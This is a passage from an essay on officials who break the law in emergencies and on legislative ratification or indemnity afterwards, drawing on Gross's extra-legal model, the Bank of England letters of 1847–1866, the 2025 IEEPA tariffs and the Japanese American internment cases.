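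But he rejects Schmitt's conclusion. Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law and answers to nobody, whereas Gross's official breaks a law that is still in force and may go to prison for it. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, similarly distinguish the model from political realism. Their example of a realist is Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State, who said of the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 that its propriety "is not a legal issue". Acheson thought that legal questions do not arise when a state's power and survival are at stake, but Gross thinks they do, and that an official who breaks the law has to answer for it.

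An official who breaks the law openly, as Gross recommends, differs from Schmitt's sovereign as long as somebody can punish the official. A president who controls the army and can postpone elections could break the law, admit it fully in public, and still end up as Schmitt's sovereign.

Gross also has a consistency problem. He attacks accommodation for assuming that governments can keep emergencies separate from normal life, yet he too needs to confine lawbreaking to emergencies. He admits this but argues that officials will use emergency powers less often if they have to break the law to get them, so less will depend on keeping the two separate. This defence is reasonable only if having to break the law does deter officials.

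### Why not let the law stretch?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, want the law to accommodate the executive's emergency measures, an approach Gross rejects. They think a government should balance liberty and security in whatever way makes the population best off overall. They would have courts defer to the executive because it knows most about the threat. McCardle reports that they also think it pointless to give judges more power in emergencies, because judges have so often deferred.

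Stretching the law has some merit. An official who can act lawfully does not have to risk his career on public approval, and the public does not see its government commit crimes. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government which breaks the law "breeds contempt for law". People who share his fear may prefer a stretched statute, since a later legislature can repeal a bad law more easily than it can stop officials from habitually breaking the law.

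Gross answers, much as Jefferson did, that an official who admits a breach confirms the rule, so nobody can later cite his act as proof that it was legal. But later officials can still point out that people forgave him. As Gross acknowledges, Machiavelli saw this problem and warned that once people get used to breaking constitutional rules for good purposes, someone will break them for a bad one.

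Liberty and security also do not always trade off against each other. Stephen Holmes, whom McCardle cites, argues that protecting liberty can sometimes increase security, for instance by keeping up morale at home. A government that locks up the wrong people reduces liberty without improving security. McCardle adds that if courts consider only harms and benefits, the executive will win every argument, because it holds the information.

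The evidence on whether courts defer to the government in emergencies is mixed. McCardle thinks judges defer less than they did in the 1940s. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that an 18-hour curfew for terrorism suspects violated their right to liberty, though it allowed one of 14 hours. Two years later it ruled that the government's use of secret evidence had made hearings unfair, even though one of the judges thought the ruling might destroy the system of controls on suspects. These decisions show that deference is not inevitable, but they came six and eight years after the attacks of 2001, so they are weak evidence of what judges would do in the first weeks of an emergency.

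### Will officials confess?

Officials have strong reasons to keep quiet about what they did. Gross himself predicts that the police in his ticking-bomb case would deny torturing the suspect or claim that it was legal. He also observes that arguments for presidential emergency action since Lincoln have consistently relied on powers supposedly inherent in the Constitution. Congress has also delegated so many emergency powers that presidents hardly need to go outside the law. A president whose lawyers will tell him that he is acting legally has little reason to say publicly that he is breaking the law.

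Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, thinks states have followed something like Gross's model. In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield after the Syrian government used chemical weapons on civilians. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck three more government sites. Most international lawyers considered the strikes illegal, because the Security Council had not authorised them and the attackers were not defending themselves. In Westbrook's account, other states act as the public that judges the strikes. Ten of them endorsed the first strike at the Security Council the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia condemned it as unlawful. In 2018 more than thirty states expressed support, while twelve called the strikes unlawful. Hardly any of the supporters claimed the law allowed the strikes, so Westbrook concludes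 that they were excusing a breach and leaving the rule intact.

Westbrook's reading of the supporters is plausible, but the attackers fit the model less well. Britain said that the 2018 strikes were lawful, and the three governments jointly argued that they were legitimate, which is not the same as admitting a breach. Many of the states judging the strikes were allies, and the list of supporters includes two of the attackers. The Security Council could not have punished any of the three, since each has a veto. Westbrook concedes that applying the model to states risks leaving their power unchecked.

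The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer objects that if an emergency can justify breaking any other rule, it can presumably justify breaking the duty to disclose. An official may sincerely believe that admitting torture would cause riots or warn a bomber's accomplices. Gross mentions this objection in a footnote. Elsewhere, Gross uses Schauer's idea that a duty survives even when something more important overrides it. He could therefore reply that the official must disclose everything once the danger has passed, but the official would decide when that was.

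Gross cannot solve this problem within his own theory, because a duty to confess does not ensure that officials will confess. The duty is much more effective where courts, journalists or colleagues are likely to find out anyway. Lincoln, for example, kept quiet about the $2 million until the House had started assigning blame.

### Can the right act deserve punishment?

The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that an official who was right to act, and who confesses, may still deserve punishment. In Walzer's account of "dirty hands", on which Gross draws, a political leader sometimes has to do something wrong to prevent a disaster. A moral leader does what is necessary and admits that he is guilty, rather than pretending that his hands are clean. Walzer says that if we could enforce moral rules as we enforce legal ones, we would honour such a man for the good he did and punish him for the bad.

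Punishing someone for doing what we would have wanted him to do sounds less odd if we think about the victim, who has suffered the same injury whatever the reason for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still owe reparations.

Schauer offers a different defence. He thinks it can be reasonable for an official to disobey the law in a particular case and also reasonable for society to insist that he obey, because other officials would wrongly claim that their own cases were just as exceptional. He believes American practice is a compromise in which officials whose disobedience turns out to be justified receive little or no punishment, while the rest suffer more than they would have for a bad but legal policy.

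Gross is more forgiving than Walzer because he suspects that officials would fail to act when they should if punishment were certain. Both could probably accept a modest penalty, which would mark the act as wrong without ruining the official. Andrew Jackson's thousand-dollar fine did roughly this until Congress repaid it.

### Could judges apply basic principles instead?

McCardle wants to keep Gross's flexibility without leaving the verdict to politics. He accuses Gross of assuming utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, because Gross says the official should promote the greatest good for the greatest number. The accusation is only partly fair. Gross does apply that standard to the obvious question, but he asks the tragic question because he thinks welfare is not the whole of morality.

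McCardle's other complaint is stronger. A person injured by an official needs an authoritative court ruling that the official wronged him, and McCardle thinks such a ruling loses much of its value if politicians can later approve the official's conduct. He is right about indemnities that cancel a judgment, but he goes too far in applying this to every kind of later approval. Congress, for example, took nothing away from the owner of the *Flying Fish* when it paid Captain Little's damages.

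His alternative is to let officials break enacted law (positive law) while holding them to fundamental constitutional principles. He calls such measures "extra-positive" because they are outside positive law but still inside the legal order. A court would first ask whether the measure was evidently necessary. Necessity would require an imminent crisis that a reasonable citizen would recognise, a threat to democratic society or to the rights of many people, and no realistic alternative. The court would then consider how badly the measure violated basic rights and fair procedure. Finally, it would decide whether the need justified the violation, bearing in mind that a society is worth preserving only if it continues to protect rights.

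McCardle cites Lord Hoffmann's opinion in a 2004 British case about terrorism suspects detained in Belmarsh prison. Lord Hoffmann distinguished a threat to people's lives from a threat to the life of the nation, by which he meant its institutions and values. He thought the Spanish Armada and the Second World War had threatened the nation in that sense. McCardle likes this approach because judges know at least as much as ministers about constitutional values, even if they know far less about military intelligence.

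Requiring that a reasonable citizen could see the danger would expose many bogus emergencies, but it would also exclude a real danger that only specialists could recognise. In other respects the test may be too easy to pass. McCardle finds that Lincoln's reasoning for suspending habeas corpus largely satisfied it, although Lincoln ignored the courts and his orders led to the military arrest of thousands of civilians. McCardle does think some of those arrests went too far and that a court should have been there to stop them.

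Another problem is that an official who passes the test has done nothing unlawful, so McCardle's model is a form of accommodation and is open to Jackson's objection that the next government can use the court's reasoning. McCardle replies that ordinary people can understand and dispute an argument about constitutional principles, so emergency rules are less likely to become part of normal law unnoticed. This is optimistic, because nobody needed legal training to understand what the Supreme Court had approved in *Korematsu*, and Jackson still thought the precedent was dangerous.

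### Which of these disputes could evidence settle?

Some of the disagreements are about values, which historical evidence will not resolve. They include whether someone who did the right thing should still be penalized, whether a majority may forgive an injury to a minority, and whether liberty and security can be weighed against each other. Posner and Vermeule could agree with Gross about every fact and still disagree with him on the last question.

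Other disagreements are about facts. Gross has a good case against accommodation only if emergency powers usually outlast the emergency. His examples are real, but he selected them, and he cites scholars who see a different pattern. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought that the protection of civil liberties in wartime had generally improved over American history. William Stuntz, a scholar of criminal law, found that judges give the police more power when crime rises and tighten the limits again when it falls. If emergency powers usually follow a similar pattern, stretching the law is safer than Gross believes. Another factual question is whether an open breach makes the next one more likely.

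The most important factual question is how often officials confess. Gross has a strong case for preferring an open breach to a stretched law, since an open breach leaves the rule clear and the official liable. But if officials hardly ever confess, the usual alternative to stretching the law is a secret breach. Stretching the law is better than that, because critics can at least read the government's legal argument and challenge it in court.

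## Does the prospect of later approval restrain officials or embolden them?

Gross relies on uncertainty about later approval to restrain officials, whereas Hilton Young feared in 1923 that each indemnity would lead them to expect another. Either could be right, depending on which breaches the legislature approves and how easily officials can hide their breaches. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates this.

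Suppose an official breaks the law and discloses it. Let q be the chance that the legislature approves, L the sanction he suffers if it refuses, and K the cost of facing judgment at all, such as legal fees, lost time and worry. On average, disclosure costs him

(1 − q)L + K

Let L be 100 and K be 5. A breach is necessary if no lawful step would avert the danger, and needless otherwise. If the legislature approves 90% of necessary breaches, the official loses an average of 15 for each one (a 10% chance of losing 100, plus 5). If it approves only 20% of needless breaches, he loses an average of 85 for each.

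| What the legislature approves | Cost of a necessary breach | Cost of a needless breach |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of necessary breaches, 20% of needless ones | 15 | 85 |
| 95% of both | 10 | 10 |
| 55% of both | 50 | 50 |
| 5% of both | 100 | 100 |

An official who values a breach at 60, either because he cares about the public benefit or because he wants the credit, will commit it if he expects to pay less than 60. If the legislature approves 95% of all breaches, necessary or needless, he commits both kinds. If it approves 5%, he commits neither, and the disaster that the necessary breach would have prevented happens. He commits only the necessary breach if the legislature distinguishes between the two kinds when deciding what to approve.

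The overall approval rate is a poor guide to how officials will behave, because their restraint depends on the difference between the penalties they expect for necessary and needless breaches. If the two kinds of breach are equally common, a legislature that approves 55% of both grants as many indemnities as one that approves 90% of necessary breaches and 20% of needless ones. But under the first legislature, an official commits both kinds because he expects a penalty of 50 either way.

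The gap deters only officials who know, or at least suspect, that a breach is needless. A frightened official who believes he has no choice expects to lose 15, whatever the legislature later decides. A strict legislature still gives him a reason to check the facts first, if he has time.

### What if he hides the breach?

An official who conceals a breach is punished only if he is discovered. Let p be the probability of discovery and M the sanction for a breach he also concealed, so his expected sanction is pM. If p is 0.1 and M is 200, the expected sanction is 20.

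He will then disclose a necessary breach, since 15 is less than 20, but hide a needless one, since hiding it costs him 20 and disclosing it would cost 85. The official who values a needless breach at 60 therefore goes ahead with it. Strictness about needless breaches has little effect because the legislature seldom learns of them. If p rises to 0.5, hiding costs 100 and he does better to disclose both kinds. For a needless breach, disclosure becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.425.

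The legislature could instead try leniency. If an official who hid a needless breach would lose 20, the legislature would have to approve more than 85% of such breaches to get them disclosed. It would learn much more about what officials were doing, but they would still lose less than 20 for a needless breach. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) reaches a similar result for ordinary offenders, such as polluters. In its model, people report themselves if the penalty for doing so is slightly below what they would expect to pay for keeping quiet. This saves the cost of investigating them, but deterrence still depends on the chance of catching people who don't report. The regulator in the model can also fix its penalties in advance, whereas a legislature cannot bind its successors to approve anything.

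Making the process of judgment more painful can backfire. Suppose years of hearings raise K from 5 to 25. Disclosing a necessary breach then carries a total burden of 35, so an official who could hide it with a burden of 20 has a reason to conceal even conduct that the legislature would have approved.

### The Bank of England letters

British governments faced much the same decision about the Bank of England three times in nineteen years, so we can see what they and the Bank learned from earlier approval. The Bank was then a private company with a public role. Under the Bank Charter Act of 1844, it could issue £14 million of notes backed by securities, but had to back any further notes with gold. When a panic increased demand for its notes, the Bank could therefore run out of notes to lend while it still had plenty of gold.

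Sir Robert Peel, the Prime Minister responsible for the act, had foreseen this. According to evidence in Hansard from the Bank's Governor at the time, Peel said that if a crisis required someone to take a grave responsibility, "I dare say men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility." Notes on The Peel Web, a history site, mention a suggestion that three ministers might sanction an excess issue in an emergency, but the act did not include this advance authorisation. Peel knowingly left ministers to break his law and answer for it later.

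They first had to consider it in October 1847, when falling corn prices ruined speculators and their lenders. The Prime Minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit. Ministers cannot set aside a statute, so they could only promise to ask Parliament for an indemnity. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, therefore go too far in describing the letter as indemnifying the Bank. The promise calmed the panic, and the Bank did not have to exceed the limit. The following February the Commons resolved, without a formal vote, that ministers had been justified.

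In November 1857, after a collapse in American trade, the government wrote a similar letter, and this time the Bank broke the law. It moved £2 million of extra notes into its lending department over two days, though the public never held more than £928,000 of them at once. The Chancellor asked the Commons for an act of indemnity on 4 December, about three weeks after the letter. He cited 1847 as a precedent and argued that the case was now stronger, because the Bank's reserve of notes had fallen to £957,000, compared with £1,547,000 before the earlier letter. He said the Commons should "refuse that indemnity" if the government had been wrong.

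The House had little evidence on which to base a refusal. One member complained, as Hansard reports, that it was about to grant an indemnity on "very slender evidence", namely the Chancellor's own speech and the government's correspondence with the Bank. The same member pointed out that ministers had committed no offence themselves but had asked the Bank to commit one. The ministers who chose the breach therefore did not need an indemnity for it, and they risked mainly their political careers.

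The bill was partly an advance authorisation, because it let the Bank go on exceeding the limit for a time while the crisis continued. After the Commons passed it, the Chancellor thanked members for their fairness. Hansard's *Select committee moved* records him saying that nothing encourages ministers to do their duty more than knowing they will face "equitable and impartial judges". In the model's terms, he was describing a high chance of approval for a necessary breach. The prospect of impartial judges should have given less encouragement to a minister considering an unnecessary breach.

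### Did people come to expect the letters?

By 1866 people plainly expected the government to suspend the Bank Charter Act in a crisis. Overend, Gurney & Company, a large London lender, failed on the afternoon of 10 May, and depositors rushed to withdraw money from other firms. The Spectator noted rumours the next day that the government had already suspended the act, which were false but calmed the market for a few hours. That evening William Gladstone, now Chancellor, announced a letter "substantially the same" as those of 1847 and 1857, and promised to ask Parliament immediately to approve any breach (Hansard). The Spectator reported the news under the title *As we expected last week, the Government empowered the Directors*.

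Historians disagree about who wanted the letter. Lewis (2016), in *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, says the Bank's Governors asked for it. Schneider (2021), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, uses the Governors' correspondence with Gladstone to argue that the pressure came from other bankers. The Governors told Gladstone on 11 May that they saw no need to break the limit. Gladstone's speech also supports her argument, since he mentioned appeals from the private and joint-stock banks.

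The Governors could stay calm because they could expect the government to rescue them if they were wrong. A bank manager complained ten years later that they had drifted towards disaster in the "happy consciousness" that the government would interfere at the last moment. Ministers also seem to have become more willing to act. The Chancellor admitted in 1857 that the 1847 letter had come after the worst was over, whereas Gladstone announced his own letter about a day after Overend failed. The speed of the crisis explains part of the difference, as Gladstone himself said, but he also had two precedents to follow.

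Parliament's scrutiny also weakened. Committees had examined the crises of 1847 and 1857, but after 1866 neither party wanted a royal commission, though the Liberal MP Sir Edward Watkin asked for one three times. Gladstone objected that it would only restart an old quarrel about monetary theory. By then a minister had very little to fear from writing such a letter, because approval was almost certain and he would face no inquiry.

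Yet the Bank did not break the law in 1866. Schneider explains that any profit on notes above the limit had to go to the Treasury, so the Bank had good reason not to issue them. Instead, it borrowed notes from other banks every evening and returned them in the morning. One bank lent it £140,000 on 15 May and continued to lend notes until 6 June. The statistician William Newmarch told a past or present Governor at dinner, "You sent the 'at round Lombard Street every night." The Bank's profits for the half-year to August were 37.7% higher than a year earlier.

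The financial condition therefore seems to have restrained the Bank more than any doubt about Parliament's approval did. This matters for drafting indemnities, because a legislature can take away the gain from a breach even if it always forgives the breach. But Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Bank ever handed its crisis profits to the government, even though it exceeded the limit in 1857, so the threat may have been weaker than it looked. The Bank also kept within the limit partly by window-dressing its accounts, so the limit may have restrained it less than those accounts suggest.

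The letters emboldened ministers in Hilton Young's sense but led to little lawbreaking. There were three letters and one breach, which was small and brief. I would not expect every kind of breach to turn out so well. The limit was a number and the Bank published weekly accounts, so it could hardly have hidden an excess issue. The breach also injured no one in the way Governor Eyre's victims were injured.

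### The effect on people who hope for rescue

The expectation of forgiveness may have had its worst effects on the behavior of bankers rather than officials. If bankers know that the government will let the Bank exceed its limit, they can take more risks and keep less cash, a problem economists call moral hazard. Thomson Hankey, a former Governor of the Bank, made this objection in 1866 to Walter Bagehot, the editor of the *Economist*, who wanted the Bank to accept a duty to lend in a panic.

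Schneider thinks the Bank limited moral hazard through what she calls "constructive ambiguity". It lent freely during the panic but refused to promise that it would do so again, or that it would save any particular firm. It had already refused to rescue Overend, whose business was unsound. Her evidence, largely letters, speeches and journalism, shows what the Governors wanted bankers to believe, but not that bankers became more careful as a result.

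Ambiguity also did harm. George Clare, who wrote a guide to the money market in 1893, blamed "all the mischief" on uncertainty about whether relief would arrive in time. Huang and Thomas think that expecting a suspension probably calmed the incipient crises of 1878 and 1890. This is plausible, since people don't need to hoard notes if they expect more to be issued.

Bagehot's proposal deals with both problems better than general uncertainty does. He wanted the Bank to lend readily to sound firms, at high interest and against good security, and to let insolvent ones fail. Sound firms could then count on help that reckless ones could not expect, and the same difference in prospects disciplines the official in the model. General uncertainty frightens sound firms as well. Dicey praised the uncertainty of indemnity for making officials cautious, but his argument would have been stronger if he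 had limited it to officials who acted needlessly.

### When the public always pays

American police officers can be almost certain that the government will pay if someone wins a civil rights case against them. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz collected records from 44 of the largest American police forces and 37 smaller ones. In the large forces, between 2006 and 2011, officers contributed to the payment in about 0.4% of the roughly 9,200 civil rights cases that ended in the claimant's favour. They paid 0.02% of the money, and governments paid the rest. Employers generally paid even when they had disciplined or dismissed the officer, or when prosecutors had charged him.

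These payments reimburse officers, so the victims keep their money. But they do little to separate a needless breach from a necessary one, because the officer pays almost nothing either way. Schwartz measured payments, so her figures don't show how officers would behave if they had to pay more. Officers can still lose their jobs or go to prison, and a city that pays large awards has a reason to train and supervise them better.

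Gross treats automatic payment as a form of ratification and thinks that even a remote threat of liability adds some deterrence. It may add a little. But when a city's lawyers arrange payment in every case, the payment involves no judgment by the public on whether the officer was right to act, and his theory relies mainly on that judgment.

The early Congress also paid routinely, but an officer had to do more to get the money. Pfander and Hunt, who studied officers' petitions, found that Congress itself decided which officers were entitled to relief. The wait could be long, as it was for Captain Little, so even an officer who felt sure of relief had good reason to avoid a lawsuit.

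Congress may have granted relief routinely because it approved nearly everything officers did, or because it was selective and officers with bad cases knew better than to petition. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of how Congress treated the doubtful cases and what happened to officers who never petitioned.

Few officers could get relief through private legislation now. According to the Government Publishing Office, Congress enacted 6,249 private measures in 1905 and 1906, most of them probably pensions, but only 159 in the ten Congresses ending around 2005.

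### Do people reward necessity or luck?

In the model, the best legislature can tell whether a breach was necessary. Real voters and legislators may find this difficult, particularly when the official prevented a disaster and so nobody saw it happen.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results of American presidential elections with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparations that would reduce the damage. A politician who wanted votes would therefore do better to spend on relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

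This finding counts against the theory that re-election can ratify a breach. An official who breaks the law to prevent a catastrophe may get less credit than one who obeys the law, lets the catastrophe happen and then sends help. But Healy and Malhotra studied lawful spending that many voters would never have noticed. Voters would notice an official who publicly confessed to breaking the law, and he could try to explain what would have happened if he had obeyed it.

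People who judge an official's conduct also find it hard to ignore how things turned out. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in five experiments for *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, including whether to perform a risky heart operation. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. They still rated the decision-maker's thinking or competence more highly when the result was good, even though most of those asked said the result should not count.

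Outcome bias can nearly eliminate the gap between an official's expected losses from needless and necessary breaches, even if the legislature is strict on average. Suppose it approves 90% of breaches that end well and 20% of those that end badly, without considering whether they were necessary. Suppose also that necessary breaches end well 60% of the time and needless ones 50% of the time, often because there was no real danger. The official's expected loss is then 43 for a necessary breach and 50 for a needless one, so the gap falls from 70 to 7.

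Unlike the students in these experiments, who judged a stranger's decision on paper, legislators can call witnesses and argue with each other. But legislators also face party loyalties and elections, so they are probably not much better at ignoring results. Jefferson advised judging an officer by what he knew at the time. The experiments suggest that people who accept this advice will often fail to follow it.

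A legislature can reduce the problem by judging early. In 1857 the Chancellor came to members within weeks, though he admitted they might have preferred to wait until the crisis was over. They therefore had to consider whether the letter had been reasonable before they knew the outcome. But they also had less evidence, and it came mainly from the government.

### Who still has something to lose?

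An American president now faces little risk of prosecution or damages for official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that charging him would pose no danger of intruding on the executive's authority. Courts may not examine his motives when they decide which acts were official, so a good-faith clause, which depends on motive, would be of little use in deciding whether an act falls outside the immunity. Presidents have also been immune from damages for official acts since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982).

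If L is close to zero, a president who discloses a breach expects to bear only K, whether Congress approves or not. Congress has no legal relief to offer him. He could still lose an election or be impeached, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, and a president in his last term won't face reelection. He may need money or new powers from Congress, as Lincoln did. Otherwise, asking for approval mostly gives his opponents a chance to attack him.

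The ruling does not give the president's subordinates the same immunity. An officer who carries out an illegal order can still face prosecution, but the president can pardon him for a federal crime as soon as he has committed it, even before anyone charges him. Although the president cannot pardon a crime in advance, he can let it be known that he will pardon it afterward. The Court treats the pardon power as his alone, so prosecutors could hardly charge him for using it.

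An officer who relies on a president's promise of a pardon takes some risk, because the president may change his mind or leave office first, and a federal pardon does not cover state crimes or private claims for damages. The promise still creates bad incentives, because the president who ordered the breach also decides whether to forgive it. He has strong reason to reward obedience and little reason to ask whether the breach was necessary.

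The officer also has to consider what happens if he refuses. Suppose he would lose his job, which he values at 30. He would refuse an order to commit a needless breach if he expected a penalty of 85 for obeying, but he would obey if a likely pardon reduced the expected penalty to 20. Officers in this position need protection for refusing illegal orders at least as much as an indemnity for obeying them.

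Private lawsuits threaten officials less than they did in Little's time. Since 1988, when someone sues a federal employee for an ordinary wrong, such as trespass, committed in the course of his job, federal law has generally made the United States the defendant instead. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court also made it very hard to bring new kinds of constitutional claims against federal officers.

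State and local officials still face constitutional suits, subject to qualified immunity. The "clearly established" test helps officials most when they do something new, as they may in an emergency, because no court is likely to have ruled on it. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* criticises the test for cutting off litigation. Yet in *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Schwartz found that courts dismissed only 3.9% of 979 suits on this ground, although the defence may also discourage people from suing.

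When an official is excused, the effect on the next official may matter more than the effect on the first. Pfander and Hunt point out that modern courts, unlike those of the early republic, often avoid deciding whether an official acted legally. A judge can now dismiss a claim because the law was unclear, without clarifying the law. The next official who does the same thing can then use the same defence.

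## What happened when later governments acted first and asked afterwards?

Since Lincoln's time, governments in a hurry have usually found some statute to cite, so they have seldom had to admit to breaking the law. Franklin Roosevelt found one for his proclamation of 6 March 1933, which closed every bank in the country through 9 March to stop people from taking out gold and currency. He had taken office two days earlier, during the worst banking panic of the Depression, when most states had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals.

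Roosevelt relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to let the President control dealings with foreign countries during the First World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) points out that the act seemed to apply only in wartime, and the country was at peace. Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had considered using the same law in February. According to the Cato Institute, Hoover's Attorney General doubted that the plan would survive a legal challenge unless Congress agreed to it afterwards.

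Roosevelt took that risk but limited it by calling Congress to meet on 9 March, the last day of the closure. Lincoln had set the date eleven weeks ahead. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act that same day, after about forty minutes of debate in the House, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

Section 1 of the act, printed in the U.S. Congress' *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (1933), "approved and confirmed" everything that the President and the Secretary of the Treasury had done under section 5(b) since 4 March. It covered measures "heretofore or hereafter taken", so the ratifying clause also authorised future measures in advance. Section 2 permanently removed the legal defect by letting the President use section 5(b) in wartime or in "any other period of national emergency declared by the President". In *Continuing in Force the Bank Holiday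 Proclamation of March 6, 1933*, Roosevelt (1933) cited the new act's approval and extended the bank closure the same day.

The closure harmed depositors, who could not reach their money and got no compensation for the delay. But it worked. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people brought their money back. If Congress had only ratified the first four days, this would be close to an ideal case, because the breach was short and public and the legislature judged it almost at once.

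### How the approved breach became a standing power

Presidents kept using the power for decades after the panic. Roosevelt used it later in 1933 to bar private ownership of gold coin and bullion. During the Cold War, presidents used section 5(b) for purposes unrelated to American banks, imposing sanctions on North Korea, Cuba, China and North Vietnam.

By the 1970s Congress could not simply repeal the power, because the sanctions depended on it. The State Department asked for section 5(b) to stay until Congress provided another legal basis for the sanctions. In 1977, Congress limited section 5(b) to wartime and put a peacetime power over foreign economic dealings into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). To use the law, a president had to declare an emergency publicly, say which powers he was using, report to Congress and renew the declaration each year.

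These conditions did not restrain presidents much. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, writes that presidents have treated IEEPA as a general power to impose sanctions. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the President can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

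In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China on 1 February, citing illegal drugs, and on almost every other trading partner on 2 April, citing the trade deficit. The Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Trump acted openly, but this was accommodation because he claimed that the statute covered the tariffs and did not admit to a breach.

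On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority thought people do not ordinarily use "regulate" to mean "tax", and that Congress names the two powers separately when it delegates both. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a familiar way of regulating imports. He also relied on a 1975 decision in which an appeal court read the same words about imports, which Congress had added to section 5(b) in 1941, to allow some tariffs. The government's case therefore depended partly on how an earlier president had stretched the power that Roosevelt acquired in 1933.

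Congress could have saved the 2025 tariffs by ratifying them, as it did in 1906 for duties that American authorities had collected in the Philippines without legal power. In *United States v. Heinszen* (1907), the Supreme Court held that the 1906 ratification defeated importers' claims for refunds, even though they had already sued. Congress has not ratified the 2025 tariffs, and Newsmax's *Senate Dems Offer Bill to Return $175B in Tariff Revenue* (2026) reports a bill that would require the government to repay them, with interest, within six months. The administration did not need to ask for approval, because it could use other tariff laws.

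The importers are still owed much of the money. The government told the lower courts that it would pay refunds if it lost, according to Mondaq's *Importers Continue To Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, and those courts let it keep collecting the tariffs during the appeals. After it lost, Trump suggested that the refunds would take years of litigation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the total owed at $166 billion, of which the government had repaid more than $115 billion by August. The government wanted to pay only importers who sued. On 10 November, lawyers for a class of more than 330,000 importers asked the trade court to order refunds for all of them.

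Many small firms have not yet been repaid because they made errors in their claims, lacked the right paperwork or could not afford lawyers. Customers who paid higher prices depend on the importers to share the refunds. No official personally owes anything. When a legislature declines to ratify a breach, the victims keep their claims, but this helps much less if they cannot easily pursue them.

### Ratifying the removal of Japanese Americans

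Executive Order 9066 did much greater harm. Roosevelt signed it on 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and it let the Secretary of War and his commanders create military areas and exclude "any or all persons" from them. The order did not name any group, but the army used it to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens.

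The order had two possible defects. No statute clearly allowed the President to remove citizens from their homes, and the Constitution might forbid removing them because of their ancestry. Congress could cure only the first defect, by ratifying the order.

The Secretary of War asked Congress for a law to enforce the order, and members introduced the bill on 9 and 10 March. The act of 21 March made it a crime to disobey military restrictions in these areas, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Senator Robert Taft called it the sloppiest criminal law he had ever seen, but neither he nor anyone else voted against it.

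The act did not say that it ratified anything. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court nevertheless found it "inescapable" that Congress had "ratified and confirmed" the President's order. The Court pointed out that the committee reports on the bill had printed the order in full and mentioned curfews. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, where he was born, had deliberately ignored a curfew for people of Japanese ancestry and refused to register for removal. The Court upheld the curfew as a proper use of the war powers. Hirabayashi had received concurrent three-month sentences on the two counts, so the Court did not have to decide whether the army could remove him.

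Unlike in 1861, Congress could realistically have refused. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, had told Congress that he did not want to impose restrictions until he could enforce them. He announced the curfew and issued his first exclusion order on 24 March, three days after the act, so Congress gave its approval before most of the harm occurred. This weakens the idea that legislatures approve breaches mainly because it is too late to undo them. The members approved this one because they agreed with it or did not care enough about the people it would hurt.

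Japanese immigrants and their American children had little political influence. The law barred the immigrants from becoming citizens, so they could not vote, and many of the children were too young to. An official who harms an unpopular minority has little reason to fear the public's judgment, and in wartime may expect its approval.

### How clearly must a legislature approve?

Mitsuye Endo's case raised the question of whether Congress could ratify an official action without mentioning it. The army removed Endo, an American citizen, from Sacramento in May 1942 and sent her to a camp run by a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority. The government conceded that she was loyal but still would not let her leave without permission, which depended partly on whether people at her destination would tolerate her.

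Neither the President's orders nor the act of March 1942 mentioned detention. Government lawyers argued that Congress had ratified it by funding the agency in 1943 and 1944, after hearing how the agency operated. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can ratify through a spending law, but held that such a law "must plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had voted the agency a lump sum for its whole programme, with nothing set aside for holding loyal citizens. The Court ordered the agency to release Endo.

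Justice Owen Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but thought the majority's reasoning was evasive. Congress had read the reports and heard the testimony, so in his view it knew what it was funding. He would have held that Congress had ratified the detention but that the detention was unconstitutional. He also warned that superiors could escape responsibility if courts blamed an unlawful policy on subordinates who had supposedly exceeded their orders.

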